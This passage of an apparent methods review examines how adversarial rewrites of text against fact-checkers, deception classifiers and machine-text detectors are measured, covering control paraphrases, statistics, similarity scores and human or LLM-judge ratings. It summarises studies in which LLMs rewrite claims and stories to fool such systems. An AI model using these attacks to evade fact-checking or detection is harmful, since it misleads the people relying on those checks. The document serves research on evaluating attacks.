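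The best predictor overall was average *surprisal*, which is essentially the mean loss behind perplexity, calculated per word instead of per token. In the fact-checking rewrites, reading ease fell, which suggests harder reading, but so did perplexity, which suggests easier reading. The eye-tracking results give more support to perplexity. But some of the drop in perplexity may come from the rewrites' greater length, and teachers' simplifications of news articles are very different from hedged political claims. The Flesch column is therefore not enough to conclude that the text became harder to read.

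A safer interpretation is that the rewrites moved to a more formal *register*, the style of language that suits a particular setting. Official and academic prose typically uses long words and long sentences, so a drop of more than 20 points across hundreds of pairs is a fair sign of this shift. The scores must be compared with a known baseline, such as the paired originals or a large sample from the same genre. A score of 40 would be normal in a financial newspaper, and *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* notes that traditional readability formulas fail to tell genres apart.

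A low score also does not indicate that an LLM wrote the text. GPT-4o wrote both the adversarial texts that averaged about 40 and the simplified versions that averaged about 54.

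## Separating the attack from length, selection and ordinary rewriting

In the fact-checking study, the successful rewrites averaged more than 20 points lower in reading ease than the originals, and their average perplexity was 47% to 65% lower. These averages don't show what caused the differences. Rewriting to fool a fact-checker may have caused them, but ordinary rewriting by the same LLM might have changed the texts just as much. The rewrites are also longer, which may explain part of the differences, and the claims whose rewrites succeeded may have been unusual from the start.

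### Change scores within pairs

Two averages can hide very different patterns. Here are five invented originals with their reading-ease scores, and two ways in which rewriting might have changed them:

| Text | Original | Rewrite, case A | Change | Rewrite, case B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 75 | −5 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 | −5 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | −5 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 45 | −5 | 50 | 0 |
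| 5 | 40 | 35 | −5 | 15 | −25 |
| Mean | 60 | 55 | −5 | 55 | −5 |

The averages would be the same in both cases, but the change scores show that every text became slightly harder in case A, while one text accounts for the whole difference in case B.

Change scores also give a more precise estimate. If the originals have standard deviation sₒ, the rewrites have sₐ, and r is the correlation between the two members of a pair, the standard deviation of the changes is

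s = √(sₒ² + sₐ² − 2r·sₒ·sₐ)

Suppose both standard deviations are 20 and r is 0.8. A high r is plausible because a rewrite of a difficult text is usually difficult too. The changes then have a standard deviation of 12.6. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average change is 1.3 points, compared with 2.8 for two unrelated groups of 100 texts. Unrelated groups would need about 500 texts each to be as precise.

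Some studies of attacks already report changes instead of two averages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, compared attacks on a detector of machine-written text and listed how much each one changed GPT-2 perplexity and Flesch Reading Ease. These are five of the attacks:

| Method | Consulted the detector? | Texts that fooled it | Change in perplexity | Change in reading ease |
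|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER-A (the team's own) | Yes | 96.6% | 35.2 | 9.2 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Yes | 71.5% | 36.2 | 15.8 |
| PWWS | Yes | 61.5% | 37.9 | 12.8 |
| Rewrite | No | 36.5% | 92.1 | 15.6 |
| Back-translation | No | 2.4% | 6.4 | 3.1 |

BERT-ATTACK, which queried the detector to guide its changes, changed reading ease about as much as a method that never queried it. The most successful attack in the table changed reading ease less than the other two that queried the detector. The size of the change in reading ease is therefore a poor indicator of whether an alteration targeted a particular system or whether it worked.

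Li and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged signed or absolute changes. A rise of 20 points and a fall of 20 average to 0 as signed changes but to 20 as absolute changes. They also report no standard deviations. The table has no control for ordinary rewriting. The methods that didn't consult the detector come closest, but they are still attacks.

### People and an LLM with the same task

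*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment. People and an LLM, Llama 3.3, rewrote short personal stories to mislead a classifier that labels them as truthful or deceptive. The stories came from Hippocorpus, a dataset in which some writers recalled real events and others invented a story from a summary. The classifier correctly labeled 78% of the unaltered test stories.

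Each attacker had to make one lie look true or one true story look like a lie, while keeping its meaning and staying within 20 words of its length. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's prediction and confidence after each one. The team used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

The team collected 330 sequences of attempts from people and 330 from the LLM. It dropped 52 of the LLM's because they contained a rewrite that was too short, and 37 of the people's because the participants failed attention checks. Independent raters then judged how well each rewrite fitted a summary of the original story. The human rewrites fitted less well than the originals, so the team removed the 70 human sequences with the lowest ratings. That left 501 sequences, 223 by people and 278 by the LLM. The 501 include sequences that never fooled the classifier.

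The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and the average change in three of the 30 linguistic features the team measured. "Thinking words" is the percentage of words that express mental processes. The detail score adds up words for perception, setting and emotion, then subtracts thinking words. According to one theory of deception, true accounts should have higher detail scores than false ones.

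| Writer and aim | Success | Reading ease | Detail score | Thinking words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, lie to truth | 52.7% | −12.5 | +0.81 | −0.91 |
| People, truth to lie | 52.2% | −5.7 | −2.96 | +1.93 |
| LLM, lie to truth | 90.6% | −32.3 | +2.26 | −1.36 |
| LLM, truth to lie | 4.2% | −37.6 | +2.57 | −2.32 |

People shifted the detail score and the use of thinking words in opposite directions for opposite goals, while the LLM shifted them in the same direction regardless of the goal. The LLM reduced reading ease most when the goal was to make true stories look like lies, but about 96% of those attacks failed.

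Total length can't explain the drop in Flesch score, because the limit of 20 words kept it nearly constant. On average, the LLM added 1.5 words and people removed 3.5. The LLM also raised the average number of syllables per word by 0.26, which lowers the score by 22 points. Its versions scored 34.5 points lower on average over both aims, so the other 12.5 points must come from longer sentences. They had 4.3 fewer sentences on average, which suggests the LLM merged many. People changed syllables per word by only 0.03, so most of the drop in their versions came from sentence length.

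### Testing thirty features at once

Pfründer and colleagues used permutation tests to see whether people and the LLM had changed a feature by different amounts. The test shuffles the labels "person" and "LLM" among the change scores many times and recalculates the difference between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed, which is useful for measures with a few extreme values.

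For a single group of pairs, the equivalent test flips the signs of the changes at random. If rewriting had no consistent effect, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The five changes of −5 in case A have 32 possible combinations of signs, and only two, all negative and all positive, are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. Ten such changes would give 0.002. In case B, flipping the one non-zero change always leaves a difference of the same size, so the p-value is 1.

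Testing many features increases the risk of finding something by chance. With 30 features, no real effects and a limit of 0.05 for each p-value, the expected number of false findings is 1.5. Pfründer and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction with a limit of 0.01. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.01 × k/30, where k is its rank, and counts every feature up to that rank as a finding. Under fairly general conditions, this keeps the expected share of findings that are false to 1% or less.

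Rewrites by people and by the LLM differed significantly on 22 of the 30 features. With that many findings, an uncorrected p-value had to be below about 0.0073 to count as significant. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would have required a p-value below 0.0003. For five features, including the three in the table, the effect of the rewriter's aim also differed between people and the LLM.

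Six of the 22 features, including reading ease, are calculated from the same three counts of words, sentences and syllables, so the 22 results are not all separate discoveries. The tests also seem to treat the 501 sequences as independent, although these draw on a shared pool of 262 stories. That should matter little for the largest effects but could affect the smallest. This part of the analysis was largely exploratory, and the team had not preregistered it.

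The result also concerns the difference between two kinds of writer, not between originals and rewrites. To compare originals with rewrites, the team trained classifiers to tell the two apart using the 30 features. Accuracy was about 80% overall, 70% to 77% with only human rewrites, and 99% to 100% with only the LLM's. The team kept both versions of each story on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by recognising the story. But they may have learned to recognise Llama 3.3's style rather than anything specific to an attack.

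### What ordinary paraphrasing can do

A *control paraphrase* is a rewrite of the same original that is not meant to fool a system. Pfründer and colleagues made 330 by having the same LLM paraphrase the stories once, with the same limits on meaning and length but no mention of deception. They dropped 22 that were too short.

These control paraphrases made 35.4% of lies pass as true. When the LLM was told to fool the classifier, 53.8% passed at the first attempt. The difference of 18.4 percentage points is the best estimate of what the adversarial instruction added. When the original was true, the success rate was 0.8% for the control and 0% for the first adversarial attempt.

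The control also accounts for *regression to the mean*. Since the team chose stories with high classifier confidence, some probably scored high partly because of chance details of wording. Almost any rewording would then lower the confidence. This affects the control and the attack equally, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Exclusions could explain some of the difference from the control. The team dropped an entire LLM sequence if any of its rewrites was too short, so long sequences were more likely to be dropped, and those were the ones that failed at first. A parallel run with another LLM contained 191 lies, while 160 remained in this one. If about 31 lies were missing and all of them had failed at the first attempt, including them would lower the rate from 53.8% to 45%, still above the control's 35.4%.

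The control isn't comparable with the final success rate of 90.6%, because the attacker had up to ten attempts per lie and the control had one. If every plain paraphrase had an independent 35.4% chance of success, 98.7% of lies would pass at least once in ten tries. The true figure would be lower, because some lies are harder to disguise than others. A fair control would also allow up to ten plain paraphrases per lie.

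Neither the paper nor its supplement reports linguistic features for the control paraphrases, so the experiment has a control for success rates but not for reading ease or the other features. Reading ease fell by 32 to 38 points in the LLM's texts, but this could happen whenever Llama 3.3 paraphrases a personal story. That explanation is fairly likely, because the falls were similar when the LLM had opposite aims. The team has published its data, so measuring the control texts may not need a new experiment.

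Without control paraphrases, a study can show how much and in what direction its adversarial texts differ from the originals, but not that the adversarial aim caused the difference, much less that the difference made the system fail.

### The successes in the fact-checking study

The study by Bethany, Chiang and their co-authors has no control paraphrases, and its comparison of texts covers only successes. Multiplying the number of claims that each system first judged correctly by its success rate gives the number of successful rewrites:

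| System | Accuracy × 500 | Success rate | Successful rewrites | Share of the 500 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 356 | 30.35% | 108 | 22% |
| Verifact | 412 | 40.34% | 166 | 33% |
| ClaimBuster | 305 | 97.02% | 296 | 59% |
| Perplexity (the service) | 431 | 19.95% | 86 | 17% |

The counts may be off by a few because three of the rates don't exactly match a whole number of successes. For example, 296 out of 305 is 97.05%, not 97.02%.

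The rewrites for all four systems are compared with the same row of averages for the originals. If that row covers all 500 claims, 414 of the originals have no counterpart among the 86 rewrites that fooled Perplexity. This matters if the claims whose rewrites fooled a system were unusual, and the team suggests that claims near a system's decision boundary should be easier to attack. If the 86 originals had an average reading ease of 55 instead of 64.4, the fall for Perplexity would be 11.7 points, not 21.1.

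The systems are hard to compare because the standard deviations are missing. The rewrites that fooled ICL scored 3.6 points lower in reading ease than those that fooled ClaimBuster. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Selection also affects the similarity scores. The team points out that average BERTScores of 0.84 to 0.86 are well above its minimum of 0.77, but the averages had to be above 0.77 because no rewrite below it could count as a success. This minimum probably also lowered the Levenshtein distances, since rewrites that share little wording with the original tend to have lower BERTScores.

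The number of attempts also varied between claims, because the LLM stopped at its first success or after ten attempts. From the sixth attempt onwards, the team gradually raised the LLM's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. More random word choices usually raise perplexity, so some of the variation in perplexity could reflect how many attempts a claim needed.

In one variant of the attack, which serves as a partial control, the LLM kept the same instructions after each failure instead of receiving revised ones. This variant succeeded on 20.1% of eligible claims against ICL, 35.9% against Verifact, 95.0% against ClaimBuster and 14.6% against Perplexity. The full method raised those rates by only 2 to 10 percentage points. But the fixed instructions still asked for changes that might challenge an automated system, so the comparison measures the effect of revising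 the instructions, not the effect of an adversarial aim. Plain paraphrasing might do nearly as well against ClaimBuster, which matches claims by their wording.

### What failed attempts add

To find out whether a feature helps an attack, a researcher has to know how common it is among failures. ICL correctly judged about 248 claims that the attack never turned into successes. Suppose reading ease fell by more than 20 points in 86 of the 108 successful rewrites, and take one failed rewrite for each of the other claims:

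| Failed rewrites with a large fall | Success rate with a large fall | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 198 of 248 | 30% | 31% |
| 99 of 248 | 46% | 13% |

In the first row, a fall in reading ease is unrelated to success, while in the second it strongly predicts success. Someone who analysed only the successes would find a fall in 86 out of 108 in both cases.

The best comparison is between failed and successful rewrites of the same claim, because they start from the same original and have the same aim. For example, if the fourth attempt fooled the system, it can be compared with the first three. The failed rewrites must have passed the checks on meaning, or the comparison would mix failed attacks with bad paraphrases.

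Even with failures included, successful and failed attacks may differ in other ways. Pfründer and colleagues asked the attackers to describe their strategy after each sequence. The LLM reported making the text sound more or less authentic in 78% of its successes and 43% of its failures. The published rates imply that about 145 of its 150 successes started from lies, while about 113 of its 128 failures started from true stories. The comparison is therefore mostly between the two aims and doesn't establish that the strategy works. For the same reason, a fact-checking study would need to analyse true and false claims separately.

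### A design that separates the causes

Each possible cause needs its own comparison:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Adversarial text and its own original | The total change |
| Adversarial text and control paraphrase of the same original | The effect of the adversarial aim |
| Successful and failed rewrites of the same claim | Which features go with success |
| The original, submitted again without changes | How often the system changes its answer by itself |

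The last of these matters for systems that use live web search or an LLM, which may answer the same claim differently on another day. If such a system had a 3% chance of changing a correct answer on each try, an attack would appear to succeed on 26% of claims within ten tries, even if the text were never rewritten.

For perplexity and reading ease, comparing the change in the adversarial text with the change in the control is the same as comparing the two texts directly, because the shared original cancels out:

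(m(a) − m(o)) − (m(c) − m(o)) = m(a) − m(c)

Levenshtein and tree edit distance still require the original, and the comparison is between its distance to the adversarial text and its distance to the control paraphrase. The same LLM should write both rewrites, with the same settings and number of attempts. If the study keeps only adversarial texts that pass a check on meaning, the control paraphrases have to pass it too.

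Length needs separate treatment, because an adversarial instruction may produce longer texts than a plain one. A regression can include it as a *covariate*, a variable whose influence the analysis allows for:

change = β₀ + β₁ × adversarial + β₂ × added length + error

"Adversarial" is 1 for an adversarial text and 0 for a control paraphrase, so β₁ is the estimated difference between them at equal added length. But if an attack works partly by making claims longer, this adjustment removes some of its real effect. The best options are therefore to report the result with and without the adjustment, or to limit length from the start, as Pfründer and colleagues did.

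Each average change should have a confidence interval. The *bootstrap* is a convenient way to get one. It draws claims at random with replacement, keeps all rewrites of each claim together, recalculates the average change, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The number of repetitions must not count as the sample size, because adding repetitions could then make almost any difference look significant. Pfründer and colleagues abandoned a planned test that would have made this mistake.

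A study that reports a standardised effect size also needs to state which standard deviation it divided by. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 20 for the scores and 12.6 for the changes, so a fall of 10 points is an effect of 0.5 or 0.8, depending on which one the study uses.

All of this depends on repeatable measurements, so a study needs to state how it cleaned the texts and how it averaged the GPT-2 scores. It also needs to name the divisor for each distance, the TF-IDF formula, the parser and kind of tree, the GPT-2 model, and the version of the readability software. Publishing the failed attempts and control paraphrases along with the successes would let other researchers recalculate the results with different settings.

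## Whether the measures agree with human readers

Researchers can ask readers whether an adversarial text keeps the original's meaning, whether it is grammatical, and whether it looks altered. The answers can differ. For example, changing "Critics say the film is bad" to "Critics say the film is not bad" reverses the meaning, but the new sentence is grammatical and looks unaltered. Changing "bad" to "b@d" keeps the meaning but looks altered.

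None of the five measures answers the question about meaning. Here are two altered versions of "The senator criticised the mayor":

| | "The mayor criticised the senator" | "The senator denounced the mayor" |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 8 | 8 |
| Words gained and lost | None | "denounced" for "criticised" |
| Tree edit distance, no words | 0 | 0 |
| Change in reading ease | 0 | +16.9 |
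| Meaning | Reversed | Roughly kept |

GPT-2 would probably assign both versions about the same perplexity. The version that reverses who criticised whom is, if anything, closer to the original by these measures.

### Scores for similarity in meaning

Researchers therefore add scores that are supposed to track meaning. One kind uses an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes for a text. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

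BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole texts. Each token gets an embedding that depends on the words around it. The program matches every token of the rewrite with the most similar token of the original, and the average similarity is the precision P. Matching every token of the original with the most similar token of the rewrite gives the recall R. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If a rewrite drops half of a claim, the remaining tokens may still match well, but recall falls because the missing half has no good match.

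Cut-offs for similarity scores have to come from human ratings, because a BERTScore of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the meaning survived, and the scale shifts with the language model used to compute it. For the fact-checking study, Bethany and Chiang's team had three graduate students judge 200 pairs of claims and rewrites, chosen to cover the whole range of similarity scores. The team then set the minimums at 0.61 for embedding similarity and 0.77 for BERTScore. It also had GPT-4o mini, a small LLM, answer two yes-or-no questions, one about meaning and one about coherence. No pair that the annotators had rejected passed all four checks, but many that they considered fine also failed.

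Finding no errors in a small sample is limited evidence that the checks are reliable. If 50 of the 200 pairs passed, for example, a true error rate of 2% would still produce no errors more than a third of the time. The team also chose the thresholds on these same pairs, so a new sample would probably give a slightly worse result. And because the attack generates up to ten rewrites per claim until one passes, there are several chances for the checks to pass a bad one.

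The annotators agreed perfectly on coherence but less well on meaning, where Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.61. Their guidelines counted two claims as equivalent if they expressed the same fundamental idea, regardless of wording, style or level of detail, so a claim that had gained "might" or "reportedly" could still pass. The thresholds reproduce this lenient reading, so they can't be used to determine whether the hedges in those rewrites changed the claims' meaning.

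### What similarity scores miss

Negation is the best-known weakness. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives a Czech example in which adding the prefix "ne" to the verb turns "Jan goes to work" into its opposite, but the two sentences are still likely to get a high similarity score. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) cites the same weakness as one reason BERTScore and cosine similarity don't reflect the quality of adversarial texts.

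Similarity scores can also be too high for nonsense. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested six attacks on review classifiers. One attack produced incoherent sentences that shared few words with the originals, yet its average embedding similarity was 68.8 on a scale where 100 means identical. They argue that only people can decide whether the original label still applies.

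### Raising the standard for word substitutions

Morris and colleagues asked all three questions about two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For meaning, crowdworkers saw both texts side by side and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. The researchers required an average of at least 4, or "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. TextFooler, for example, changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

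The wording of the question affects people's ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked to rate how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high ratings to sentences that share many words, even when the meanings differ, so their ratings would partly measure edit distance. Even with the better question, only about five of the ten people who rated each pair chose the same answer, so a study needs several ratings per text.

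LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules, found more grammatical errors in the adversarial text than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's pairs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun ("a grates, lanky flick"), which occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the adversarial texts.

To test suspicion, the researchers mixed film-review sentences altered by TextFooler with originals and asked people which ones a computer had altered. People were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They thought 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals were altered.

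Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed on average that the changes kept the meaning. They ended up requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and at least 0.98 between the whole texts, with no new errors found by LanguageTool.

| Texts | Meaning before | Meaning after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
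| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. The grammar rule caused almost none of the drop in success. Without that rule, the attack succeeded on 11.6% of film-review sentences, compared with 52.9% without the limit on word similarity. Most of TextFooler's original successes therefore depended on replacements that people wouldn't accept as synonyms.

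The limit of 0.98 is much higher than the 0.61 in the fact-checking study, but the two came from different language models and shouldn't be compared directly. The suitable limit also depends on the kind of alteration. A text with one wrong word still closely resembles its original, so only a very high limit can exclude it, but that limit would probably also exclude most good full rewrites.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

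Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a much larger survey, with 378 participants, for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They used nine word-based attacks on film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five adversarial texts mixed with five unrelated originals, without knowing which was which.

| | Adversarial texts | Unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Given the correct label (positive or negative) | 71.86% | 88.78% |
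| Suspected of alteration by a computer | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Average clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

People put 28.14% of the adversarial texts in a different class from the original, which is the figure featured in the study's summary. But they also gave the "wrong" label to 11.22% of unaltered texts, because some reviews are ambiguous. The difference of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of how often altering a text changed its apparent verdict.

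The average also hides large differences between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, people chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. For four others, including TextFooler, their accuracy was not significantly lower than on unaltered texts.

If half the texts were altered, people would be right 69.5% of the time at these suspicion rates, almost exactly the figure Morris and colleagues found. Suspicion was also closely related to clarity. Participants suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts whose meaning they called "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they called "very clear".

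Dyrmishi and colleagues also compared the ratings with the share of words each attack changed, which is the normalised word distance when words are replaced one for one. Readers found texts with more changed words more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. But the share of changed words did not correlate significantly with whether people chose the correct label, or with the proportion of changed words they could find. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a text has kept its label, since one badly chosen word can be enough to change the label.

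Part of the correlation with suspicion may come from differences between attacks. Two of the nine attacks changed at most 20% of the words, and one of these, FGA, aroused the least suspicion. The survey also deliberately included many heavily altered texts. More than a quarter of the ratings in its first part were for texts with about 35% to 40% of their words changed, whereas TextFooler changed 18.9% on average in the film-review sentences that Morris and colleagues tested. The overall suspicion rate of 60% may therefore be too high for the typical output of some of these attacks.

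The grammar results are harder to trust. When participants saw both versions, they thought 40.6% of the adversarial texts had gained errors, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. The gap suggests that people count awkward wording as bad grammar, or that LanguageTool misses many errors.

The study also found, oddly, that people noticed grammar errors more often in texts they took for human writing than in texts they thought a computer had altered. This may be a coding error. The questionnaire asked whether each text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as a report of errors, correcting it would reverse the finding. The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. BERT-ATTACK has the lowest share of texts with reported errors and the highest share with reported *added* errors, while CLARE shows the opposite pattern.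 Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two shares is −0.91.

Both human studies cover attacks published between 2018 and 2021, before LLM rewriting was common. Those attacks mostly swapped words one at a time, and many of the faults readers noticed came from substitutes that didn't fit the sentence. An LLM that rewrites a whole text avoids most of these faults, so the suspicion rates don't apply to full rewrites.

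### Readers and automatic scores on fluent rewrites

You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, compared automatic scores with the judgements of seven readers. The texts were altered film reviews meant to corrupt a classifier's training data, which is a different kind of attack, but the comparison is still informative. ParaScore is an automatic rating of paraphrase quality, and three of the ten kinds of altered text show the problem:

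| Alteration | ParaScore | Readers' rating of meaning (1–5) | Altered texts that readers missed | Change in GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same out-of-place phrase inserted in each text | 0.939 | 3.27 | 22% | −123 |
| Paraphrase with a fixed sentence structure | 0.911 | 2.10 | 38% | −197 |
| Plain LLM paraphrase | 0.913 | 3.91 | 94% | −267 |

The inserted phrase got the highest ParaScore of the ten kinds of text, presumably because it left most of the original in place, but readers noticed it most often. You and Lowd found only weak correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings. Calculated from their averages for the ten kinds, the correlation with readers' ratings of meaning is −0.24 for ParaScore and −0.19 for embedding similarity.

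They also found changes in perplexity hard to interpret, but on the same averages, perplexity matches readers' results slightly better than the other scores do. Readers tended to miss more of the altered texts when perplexity had fallen further, with a correlation of −0.49. Ten averages are too few to rule out chance for any of these figures.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, to rewrite English passages so that translation programs would do worse on them. Ten people rated the originals, rewrites from before the training, and rewrites from after it. An LLM judge and LanguageTool scored the same three kinds of text.

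| | Original | Rewrite before training | Rewrite after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, people (1–100) | 67.10 | 64.43 | 60.01 |
| Naturalness, LLM judge (0–100) | 81.97 | 91.75 | 87.22 |
| Grammar, people (1–100) | 69.75 | 74.79 | 67.13 |
| LanguageTool errors per text | 3.45 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

People rated both kinds of rewrite as less natural than the originals, while the LLM judge rated both as more natural. Only the direction of the difference can be compared between people and the judge, not the scores themselves. People also rated the rewrites from before training as more grammatical than the originals but less natural, so a grammar check can't replace asking about naturalness.

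In one example, an attempt to "flog poshness to the little people" became a "swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". The rewrite has no obvious grammar mistake and uses short words, but few people would write it. It also changes the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to mixing with them. The people in the study didn't rate whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

Some details weaken the comparison. The human ratings cover 50 passages, while the automatic averages cover the whole collection. The readers were native German speakers with advanced English, which suited the task of judging translations but is less suited to judging natural English. LanguageTool's error count was part of the reward during training, so a low count afterwards is expected. The judge was an earlier version of the LLM that produced the rewrites, from before its extra training, so its scores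 may be biased toward its own style. Zogaj and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores are rough diagnostics, not calibrated estimates of what people think.

Readers don't always find fluent rewrites less natural. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports human ratings of rewritten research paper abstracts. The methods didn't differ significantly in naturalness, but one failed to keep the meaning. In Pfründer and colleagues' study of true and false stories, the LLM's rewrites followed the summary of the original story better than the human rewrites did. For LLM rewrites, asking readers about meaning may therefore separate good adversarial texts from bad ones better than asking about naturalness.

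### LLM judges

LLM judges have agreed more closely with human readers in other studies. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of translations in five languages with those of native speakers, and the correlation was at least 0.73 in every language. It was only 0.27 to 0.62 for two standard automatic scores, COMET and chrF++, which is based mostly on overlapping strings of characters. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), an LLM's fluency ratings of 100 texts correlated with human ratings at 0.86, and the averages were nearly equal, at 4.34 and 4.39.

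But a high correlation isn't enough for adversarial texts. Suppose a judge ranks both the originals and the rewrites in the same order as people do, each within its own group, but adds 15 points to every rewrite. Its correlation with people could be high within each group, but it would be wrong about which group is more natural. The results of Zogaj and colleagues look like this kind of bias. A study should therefore check the judge's average error separately for originals and rewrites.

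Repeating the judgement doesn't reveal such a bias. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) finds that a judge can be very consistent with itself but agree little with people. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges often changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the instructions without changing the task.

"Same meaning" is also too vague as an instruction. In *SPARTA* (2025), a study of adversarial paraphrases, researchers had to rewrite the judge's instructions, accept only its top score of 5, and use a separate program to filter out changes in capitals and final punctuation. They then tested these fixes against human judgements.

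### What "imperceptible" could mean

Readers can find any visible edit when they have the original beside it, so "imperceptible" needs a weaker definition for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that attacks should aim for the rate at which readers suspect unaltered texts, which was 21.43% in their survey. An adversarial text is then imperceptible if readers flag texts like it no more often than ordinary ones.

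The result also depends on what readers know and how much they have to read. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers received an altered research paper, were told which method had altered it, and had to mark the paragraph that looked most tampered with. Synonym changes were hard to find even when readers knew to look for them. In the short reviews used by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants identified 45% of the changed words in texts they suspected had been altered, without knowing how many words had been changed. A few odd words are much easier to overlook in a long paper than in a 50-word review.

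When an LLM has rewritten the full text, a reader may recognise its style and answer "computer-altered" even if the rewrite was not adversarial. The comparison texts should therefore include control paraphrases as well as untouched originals. If readers flag adversarial rewrites and control paraphrases equally often, they are detecting the LLM's style rather than the attack.

### When to use people

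Automatic measures are cheap, and other researchers can repeat the calculation because the same program with the same settings gives the same number every time. Human ratings vary with the wording of the question, the choice of readers and their patience. The checks also have to be made while the attack is running. The fact-checking study attacked about 1,500 combinations of claim and system, with up to ten attempts each. At the 6 cents a rating that Morris and colleagues paid, ten ratings for each of 15,000 attempts would have cost $9,000, and the attack would have had to wait for the ratings.

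Cost doesn't justify leaving people out altogether, though. At the same rate, ten ratings for each of 100 finished pairs cost $60. If people reject 10 of those pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, precise enough to detect the kind of failure Morris and colleagues found.

Edit distances, term shifts, perplexity and reading ease can describe how a text changed, and researchers can use a similarity score to discard obviously bad rewrites before anyone reads them. But if a study claims that its texts kept their meaning or would escape notice, it should support the claim with human ratings of a random sample of the texts that passed the automatic checks. The study should ask raters the three questions separately and publish their disagreements along with the averages.
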